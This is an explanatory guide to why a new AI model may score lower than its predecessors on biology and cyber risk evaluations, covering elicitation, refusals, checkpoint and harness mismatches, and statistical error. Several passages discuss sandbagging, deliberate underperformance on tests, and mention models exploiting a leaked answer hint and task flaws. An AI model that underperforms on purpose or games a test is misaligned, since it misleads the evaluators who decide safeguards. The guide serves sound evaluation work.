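# Interpreting a new AI model that scores lower than its predecessors on risk evaluations

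## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and why a newer model can score lower

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as troubleshooting experiments with a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. Several of the leading AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and some also give outside testers early access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skill at cyberattacks, among other things. The nonprofit SecureBio focuses on biology, and the company Irregular focuses on hacking. Practice varies a lot between developers. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, listed detailed biology and cyber evaluations for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but found no mention of cyber evaluations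 for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Developers use the results to decide on safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a capable model. A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which those rules require stronger safeguards. No single test measures a threshold directly, so the developer picks several evaluations as indicators and sets a mark for each, often based on human experts' scores. It reports the outcome in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four evaluations that inform the "High" threshold for biology, which concerns helping novices create known threats. GPT-6 Astra passed the mark on three of them, and OpenAI treated the model as High. OpenAI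 added that two of the three may be saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them.

Newer models usually beat the earlier models that evaluators compare them with, but not on every task. In AISI's tests, newer models did worse on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* (July 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had mixed biology results, and Zvi Mowshowitz worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model might be underperforming on purpose.

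### A knowledge test and an agentic test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a knowledge test of 322 questions written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones to get credit. A random guess succeeds about one time in sixteen with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI compares its models against a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

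An agentic test gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. In The Last Ones, which AISI built, the goal is to take over a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The software around the model in a test is called the harness. It provides the model's tools, instructions and memory, and limits its time or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say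 whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

An evaluator makes many more choices when setting up a harness than a quiz, and each choice can change the score even though the model stays the same.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A score can describe what a model is able to do, what it tends to do when asked, or what its safeguards let through to a user, and these are easy to confuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates a system's capabilities from its propensities and treats the science of measuring either as nascent. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measuring only a model's knowledge overstates risk, because the model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. Its refusal rate alone understates risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give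 usable help on the few it answers.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows ability and the effect of safeguards separately on one task, getting around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The testers used several variants of the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one point in its training) with different safeguards switched on. A variant without biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%, which is a measure of ability. An early variant that kept its trained refusals but ran without the external filters refused only 2.1% of requests. With the full production safeguards, the system blocked every request, so that result doesn't show how well the model could do the task.

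Refusals also distort scores meant to measure ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that textbooks rarely cover. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had fully or partly refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio instead reports a refusal-corrected score, computed only over the questions the model did not refuse, which would give about 86% on OpenAI's figures. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, so anyone comparing raw scores could easily have mistaken better safety training for lost knowledge.

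### A simplified formula

A small formula helps to keep the possible causes of a fall apart:

S = C × e × a + m

S is the score, and C is the share of the tasks that the model could solve with strong elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. The factor e is the fraction of that ability that the test elicits, and a is the fraction of tasks that the model honestly attempts. The last term, m, is measurement error, which can be positive or negative and includes luck, faulty grading and leaked answers.

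Here is an invented case in which m is zero. The last two rows change one factor at a time for the new model.

| Case | C | e | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 0.95 | 1 | 57% |
| New model | 70% | 0.80 | 0.95 | about 53% |
| New model, every task honestly attempted | 70% | 0.80 | 1 | 56% |
| New model, elicitation as good as the old model's | 70% | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 63% |

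The new model is ten points more capable than its predecessor but scores almost four points lower. Weak elicitation alone would have reduced its score to 56%, just below the predecessor's 57%. The missing 5% of honest attempts would not have been enough on its own to put the new model below its predecessor.

Working backwards from the score to C is much harder. If the evaluator knows only that the new model scored 53% and that e × a is between 0.7 and 1, C could be anywhere from 53% to 76%, so the new model could be weaker than the old one or a good deal stronger.

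An ordinary limit on tokens can give the two models different values of e on the same test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran three generations of models with token budgets far above the usual ones. The newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, and the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the others. That result rests on 12 problems and the gains varied widely, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The effect also depends on the test, since nearly doubling the budget on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. Where it occurs, a fixed limit keeps the newer model further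 below the score it could reach with a larger budget.

The formula only helps keep track of the factors that affect a score. The values of *e* and *a* vary from task to task, and a tight budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. Nobody observes *C* directly, because any estimate of it depends on how hard evaluators tried to elicit the ability. A refusal that the grader marks as a failure lowers *a* just as a deliberate failure does, although the two mean very different things.

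### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that solves a task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports an example in a footnote. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in one cyber suite on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit so that scores are comparable over time, and accepts that they understate what models can do.

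Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, in April 2026. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the April version could have done it, but it does mean that concluding in April that Mythos Preview couldn't would have been unwise.

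OpenAI describes its own results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" for much the same reason. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a model that lacks the ability being tested. On this argument, tests of behaviour alone put no upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates, and more elicitation by the same evaluator would not help. The argument concerns what is possible and does not estimate how often real models imitate less capable ones in this way.

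Evaluators can allow for this asymmetry by adding a margin. In a 2024 example protocol, the research group METR had the evaluator adjust the measured score to account for further elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

Successes need scrutiny too. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim checkpoints had found a variable name in the test environment that revealed that each set of five candidates contained exactly one right answer. If a leak like that raised a predecessor's score, a newer model can score lower after the leak is closed without being less capable.

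### Five explanations for a fall

1. The comparison is unequal. The two models faced different versions of the test, different harnesses or different rules for scoring refusals, so that e, a or m differs for reasons on the evaluator's side.
2. The fall is chance, which is part of m. METR saw large differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.
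3. Elicitation was too weak for the new model, so e is low. The difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with stronger elicitation is the elicitation gap. An equal comparison does not rule this out, since a harness that suited the old model may suit the new one badly.
4. The model was sandbagging, which means underperforming deliberately on the test. In the formula, a falls.
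5. The model really is less capable, so C fell. This might happen because the developer changed the training mix, the data and tasks on which it trains a model and their proportions.

The checks for these explanations are best done in the same order, roughly from least to most work. Comparing two set-ups requires carefully reading two system cards and perhaps re-running the old model. A first check for chance requires arithmetic on existing results. Checking elicitation requires new runs, often with much larger budgets, and sometimes extra training. Searching for sandbagging may require the model's unedited reasoning or access to its internal workings, which an outside tester may not have. A real loss of capability is hard to demonstrate directly, so an evaluator mostly infers it by ruling out the other explanations, with help from the developer's training records.

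The checks that take the least effort also come first because the others are hard to interpret without them. If the new model had a tenth of its predecessor's token budget, for example, that difference might explain the entire shortfall, and an investigator who hadn't checked the budget could be looking for sandbagging needlessly. METR asked for an even more basic check, in which someone reads the transcripts of failed runs and works out why each one failed, in case the fault lay in the task, the scoring or the software. The one exception to the order is when a model's written reasoning contains a plan to fail on purpose, which the evaluator should follow up immediately.

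Finding one cause does not rule out the others. In the invented case, fixing the elicitation would raise the score from 53% to 63%, and an evaluator might stop there because the new model had now beaten the old one. But the score would have been 66.5% if the model had also honestly attempted every task.

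## Setting up the comparison between the new model and its predecessors

Before asking why a new model scored lower, an evaluator has to choose which earlier model to compare it with and then confirm that both took the same test. A mistake at either step can create an apparent drop in score even when the new model is no worse than its predecessor.

### Choosing the predecessor

The predecessor can be the previous model in the same product line, the developer's most capable existing model, or a model of about the same size and price. The previous model in the line is best for finding the cause of a lower score, since it probably shares most of its training methods with the new one. The most capable model matters more for judging risk, because a new model adds little danger if people can already use a stronger one. That comparison can also affect how much testing a model gets. According to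 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company may skip expensive studies for models that do not push the frontier, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Comparing models by size and price shows whether customers get more or less ability for the same money. Outsiders rarely know a model's size, though, and price is a rough substitute for it. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI mostly compares it with.

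Product names are a poor guide to which models to compare. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol is the flagship of a family of three, and Terra and Luna are cheaper models. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. Comparing GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means comparing an everyday model with a former flagship. In August 2026, two versions were in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI distinguished them by month of release.

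Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. On cyber tests, its classifiers consistently pass the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its results are nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Comparing Fable 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5 would therefore make cyber ability seem to have fallen sharply. Anthropic avoids this by running its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. The previous generation showed a smaller gap of the same kind. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June card, reports that Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests. On one of them, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8.

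When sizes and lines are mixed like this, scores listed in release order can rise and fall even while every product line improves. Suppose a developer alternates between large and small models, which score 60%, 45%, 66% and 53%. The score falls twice, by 15 and 13 points, even though the large line gained six points and the small line gained eight. This could easily have happened with OpenAI's two November models, Astra and Sol, which came out on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. If Sol had come out a month after Astra, it would have looked like a step backwards.

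A smaller model can score higher than an older one. The Decoder reported that Terra and Luna both ranked above GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined index of self-improvement tasks. So when a small model scores lower than its predecessors, its size is a possible explanation that still needs checking. The safest practice is to choose the comparisons before seeing any scores, and to compare the new model with at least the previous model in the line and the developer's most capable model.

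### Laying out the results by domain

A single drop in score is easy to over-interpret, so the evaluator should put every available result in one table, including scores that rose. Here is part of such a table for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with figures that OpenAI published from its own tests and from tests by SecureBio and Irregular.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
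| Biology | SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | −0.6 |
| Biology | SecureBio's WCB test | 67.6% | 61.6% | −6.0 |
| Biology | Reproducing published AI models for biology | 69% | 83% | +14 |
| Biology | Predicting which virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | −0.001 |
| Biology | Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Biology | Protein binding (retired) | 7.6% | 0.0% | −7.6 |
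| Biology | DNA design (retired) | 13.7% | 11.3% | −2.4 |
| Cyber | Reverse engineering, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | +30.5 |
| Cyber | Breaking out of sandboxes | 4.5% | 45.5% | +41.0 |
| Cyber | Attacking real software and hardware | 15.0% | 38.1% | +23.1 |
| Cyber | Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% | +32 |

Every cyber score rose by more than 20 points, so Astra is clearly not weaker in general. In biology, two scores rose, three fell and two hardly changed.

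The largest fall is on the protein-binding test, where Astra's score of exactly zero is odd because choosing at random among the five candidates should give the one right answer about a fifth of the time. Astra may have answered in a way that earned no credit, such as naming several candidates, but OpenAI doesn't say. The DNA test is weak evidence too, because it scored designs against the predictions of other AI models rather than laboratory results. The six-point fall on SecureBio's WCB test therefore most needs explaining.

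Where the falls appear is a clue to what to check next.

| Where scores fell | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Almost everywhere | An early checkpoint, a smaller model, a lower token limit, a broken harness |
| In one domain | Refusals and safeguards in that domain, a changed training mix, sandbagging |
| On agentic tests but not on knowledge tests | Tools, harness, limits on time and tokens |
| On one test | A new version of the test or its grader, a leak that someone has closed, chance |

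These are only starting points, since an early checkpoint and a smaller model can produce the same pattern. When scores fall in one domain, it helps to add harmless tests from the same field. If a model does worse on questions about dangerous viruses but better on ordinary molecular biology, it hasn't become worse at biology in general, and refusals, sandbagging or training aimed at the dangerous material become more likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.7's reduced cyber ability shows that a developer may want such a gap.

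Splitting a single test into its parts can help in the same way. Anthropic ran its own virus-shell test under five conditions, which differed in the software and data the model received. Mythos 5.1 got the highest score in two conditions and did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in two others. The two conditions where it did worse supplied public data on a different type of the virus, which could mislead the model. Anthropic looked at the runs and found that both models had judged the data similarly but corrected for the problem differently. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not lost any relevant ability, which seems reasonable given its results in the other conditions.

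### Telling a weaker model from an uneven one

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic fits its own version, the AECI, to internal benchmark results. The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test at the same time. A common form is:

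expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model with A equal to D should score 50%. Anthropic chooses the values of A, D and k that best match all the known scores. The scale has no natural starting point, so Anthropic sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. To get error bars, it repeats the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

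An evaluator can use the fitted values to predict a model's score on a given test. For example, suppose an invented biology benchmark has a difficulty of 158 and a k of 0.2. A predecessor with an index of 160 should score about 60%, and a new model with an index of 161 should score about 65%. Suppose the new model scores 50% instead, but its other scores haven't dropped. If the model were weaker overall, its index would have to be about 158, and its other scores would have dropped too. The 15-point shortfall is therefore specific to this benchmark or its domain. The evaluator should calculate the index without the disputed test, because otherwise the low score would reduce the index used to predict it.

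Real index values are much less precise than this. In September 2026 Anthropic gave these:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

The intervals overlap so much that the index can't reliably rank the three. It could still rule out a large general decline.

Index values from different dates are not comparable, because Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models, which changes the old values. The notes site jc-aiwiki recorded 161.29 for Mythos 5 in June, almost two points above the September figure. Opus 5's 160.73 is higher than Mythos 5's value in the September fit, but someone who used the June value for Mythos 5 would report a fall.

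OpenAI has its own index, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI), which Mowshowitz covers in a review of the GPT-6.2 system card. It appears from its name to use the same Epoch method. Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones because the underlying benchmark results differ. Comparing an OECI value with an AECI value calls for at least as much caution.

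The choice of benchmarks can also change the answer. OODA Loop reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general Intelligence Index but well ahead on its Coding Agent Index. Even if a model has a high index score and a low biology score, we can't tell from those scores why the biology score is low, since sandbagging on the dangerous tests alone would produce the same pattern.

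### Checking that both models took the same test

For each test on which the score fell, the evaluator should be able to answer eight questions about both models.

1. Checkpoint: which version of the model did the developer test, and with which safeguards?
2. Test version: were the questions, answer format and scoring formula the same?
3. Harness: did both models get the same instructions, memory and encouragement to continue?
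4. Tools: could both models browse the web, run code and use the same specialist software?
5. Budget: did both have the same limits on tokens, turns and time, and the same reasoning effort?
6. Attempts: how many did each model get, and is the score an average or a best result?
7. Grader: did the same person, program or answer key mark both?
8. Refusals: did they count as failures or successes, or did the evaluator leave them out?

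When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers of its system card noticed that o1 had scored below the earlier o1-preview on some tests. Mowshowitz collected the responses in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered that OpenAI had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than the preview. This explanation rests on Roon's posts, and OpenAI gave Mowshowitz no substantive reply before he published. If Roon was right, the lower scores came from a model that customers never used. More seriously, OpenAI would have released a more capable model than the one it tested for danger.

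Using more than one checkpoint is normal, and developers sometimes have good reasons for it. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered the final model's results. The reader just needs to know which version each score came from.

Quite different tests can share a name. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for a single correct answer. When SecureBio used its recommended all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier single-answer format may have been saturated. The scores in that format did not show o3's nine-point gain, and they could have missed a loss in the same way.

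The scoring formula can also determine whether a new model scores above or below its predecessor on the same set of answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before any adjustment. Long answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers under 2,000. GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters and Astra 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5.

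ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic runs it in two ways. In one, the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the harness prompts the model to keep trying if it gives up before using its 300 turns. If an evaluator compared one model's score from the first setup with another's from the second, the difference would reflect the prompting as well as the models.

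Two models can also use the same budget differently. On CoBench, in which models diagnose engineering problems that Anthropic's staff once solved, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but the staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations with the same token budget. This explanation is tentative because it rests on Anthropic's impression of its own product.

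Sometimes the settings are wrong. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. Astra's corrected scores are higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on three of the four versions of the test and equal on the fourth. The notice doesn't identify the faulty setting or give the old scores, so readers can't tell how much the error changed the scores. Errors in describing the settings are easier to miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first gave "max effort" as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test, and Anthropic changed it to "high effort" two days later. Anyone who had repeated the test from the first description would have used the wrong setting.

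Anthropic and OpenAI both report an ExploitBench figure that combines a model's results over several attempts, but Anthropic uses three attempts and OpenAI uses five. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching some step on each independent attempt, it will reach the step at least once 66% of the time with three attempts and 83% of the time with five. The number of attempts alone can therefore produce a 17-point difference.

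**Grader.** In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks. It correctly answered 91.4% of SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, while the older o3 got 95.4%. The o3 version tested could also browse, so the tools were equal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company then reviewed answers by hand and found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key. For instance, some keyed answers matched Wikipedia, which may itself have been wrong.

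This probably explains part of the fall, but it is hard to know how much. The fall of four percentage points is about 160 questions, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were faulty. The agent also scored lower than o3 on PersonQA, a similar test about people (94.3% against 96.6%), and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Correcting the answer key and marking both models' saved answers again would have been a better check.

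Graders also need a rule for handling cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. METR (2026) faced this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It then estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of its figures for the model a robust measurement, and it would make little sense to call a later model weaker because its estimate was below 71 hours.

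GPT-6 Astra scores 55.78% on the Virology Capabilities Test, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score for a pre-release checkpoint was 57.8%. A predecessor that scored 60% would be behind Astra if refusals count as successes, but ahead of it on the other two figures.

### Rerunning the predecessor

Rerunning the predecessor under the current settings fixes most of these mismatches. Anthropic did this in September 2026 after updating its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to work with newer models' reasoning settings.

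| Model | Earlier version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 0.58 |

Without the rerun, a reader would have compared Mythos 5.1's 0.58 with the older scores and found that it beat Mythos 5 and trailed Opus 5. The scores from the updated version reverse both results. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these differences meaningful, and they may well be due to chance, but the example shows that an apparent fall can depend on which version of the evaluation produced the predecessor's score.

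Ideally, the evaluator runs both models under both the old and the new settings. The four results separate the effect of the settings from the difference between the models. They also show whether the new settings favour one model, which rerunning only the predecessor can hide. If only the scoring has changed, the evaluator can regrade the saved answers instead of running the models again. For a smaller change, a correction may be enough. When OpenAI made the grader for a multilingual test stricter, it kept the older model's scores but warned that they would be about 3% lower under the new grader.

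Evaluators cannot always rerun the old model, because the developer may have withdrawn or changed it. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it first launched, and that scores from its previous system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. If nobody can rerun the predecessor, "not comparable" is the accurate entry in the table.

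### What model reports leave out

Outside reviewers often can't answer the eight questions because developers don't publish the necessary information. Reed and two colleagues used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, to assess three reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the number of runs and the grading method. For most of the benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently. All three then settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

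At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but the documentation for any single benchmark met far fewer. For its best-documented benchmark, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. The reports also left out different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not confidence intervals.

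No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question or stated what result would prove its conclusion wrong. None fully described its elicitation either, which is the most damaging omission for anyone comparing two models, because that description would include most of the details about harness, tools and budget.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' reports at the time were probably worse. The reports predate the standard, and some later ones are more detailed. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, gives the time limit, token allowance and number of attempts for its protein and RNA tasks. A reviewer who finds one of the eight answers missing should ask the developer for it and, until it arrives, treat the lower score as unexplained, not as evidence that the new model is less capable.

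## Testing whether the difference is larger than chance

Even when two models take the same test under the same settings, their scores differ partly by chance. The questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats both as sampling error and gives formulas for testing whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would explain.

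### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For n independent questions marked right or wrong and a score of p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. When two models' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

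SE of difference = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

In an invented test of 200 questions, the old model scores 62% and the new one 56%. The standard errors are 3.4 and 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.9. The 95% interval for the change runs from −15.6 to +3.6 points, so the true change could be anything from a large loss to a modest gain.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares the models question by question. With r as the correlation between the two models' results on each question, the formula becomes

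Paired SE = √(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × r × SE_old × SE_new)

If r is 0.6, the standard error drops to 3.1 and the interval narrows to between −12.1 and +0.1. A correlation of about 0.6 would arise if the models got the same result on 160 questions, only the old model was right on 26, and only the new model was right on 14. The test then uses only the 40 questions where their results differed. If the models were equally good, the old one would be right on at least 26 of those 40 about 4% of the time. This is suggestive, but it just misses the usual one-sided threshold of 2.5%.

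A paired comparison requires no extra runs, but it needs each model's result on every question, and outside reviewers usually see only totals. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. If the models refused different questions, the paired comparison should cover only the questions both answered.

Below is the smallest drop in score that would be statistically significant on tests the size of the four that inform OpenAI's High threshold for biology, assuming scores near 50% and one answer per question.

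| Test | Questions | Unpaired | Paired, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 17.9 points | 11.3 points |
| Published protocols | 108 | 13.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 11.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |

By the same arithmetic, Astra's six-point fall on SecureBio's WCB test would be statistically significant if the test had at least about 490 questions, or about 195 if the results were paired with a correlation of 0.6. OpenAI reports the fall but not the number of questions or a confidence interval.

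Reliably detecting a real fall takes even more questions. To have an 80% chance of producing a significant result, the true fall must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.7 points in the paired 200-question example. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. With the variances in the invented example, it would take about 1,700.

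### Related questions and repeated runs

These formulas assume that each question is a fresh piece of evidence. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage or experiment, and a model that misunderstands the material may get all of them wrong. The correction adds up how far the results within each group move together:

Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

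The 156 questions on unpublished protocols need this correction because OpenAI's experts wrote three for each of 52 protocols. If a model's results on the three were perfectly correlated, the test would have only 52 independent questions, and the interval around Astra's 48.4% would widen from about ±8 points to about ±14. The correct width is probably between the two. Tests that include reworded versions of the same question need the correction too. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals and corrects its intervals for this.

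Running each question several times reduces only the luck in the model's answers. With K runs per question, the variance of the score is

(variance between questions + average variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repeats would remove two thirds of the variance and narrow the interval by about 42%. The benefit may be much smaller on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14%, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues kept the randomness in the models' answers fairly low, and the interval would probably narrow more if it were higher.

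Repeats can help more with a paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the variance between questions. If two models have the ratio of run variance to question variance that was typical in that study, and their true success rates correlate at 0.8 across questions, repeats can narrow the interval for the difference by up to 39%.

Counting every repeat as a new question is a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that treating 99 problems run five times as 495 independent results made the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. Safety reviewers care about that prediction because a would-be attacker won't be working on the test questions.

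### Small tests of agents

Agents take many steps, so an early difference can send two attempts at the same task down different paths. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed, so a comparison of two single runs could have shown a five-point drop even though the agent was the same. Yet many agent benchmarks report a single run with no interval, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

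Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, is a poor way to get steadier scores. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary at temperature zero, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who lowers the temperature could therefore cause the drop they are trying to explain.

Many agentic tests of dangerous capabilities have too few tasks or attempts for the standard formula to be reliable. It gives a model that fails every attempt a standard error of zero, as if its failure were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, were also too narrow. They recommend the Wilson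 interval, a formula that works better for small samples, or a Bayesian calculation.

Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network takeover give a Wilson interval from 11% to 60%. If a successor failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would go to the older one by chance about 11% of the time. Ten attempts per model are therefore too few to show that the newer model has lost the ability.

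### Why the upper end of the interval matters

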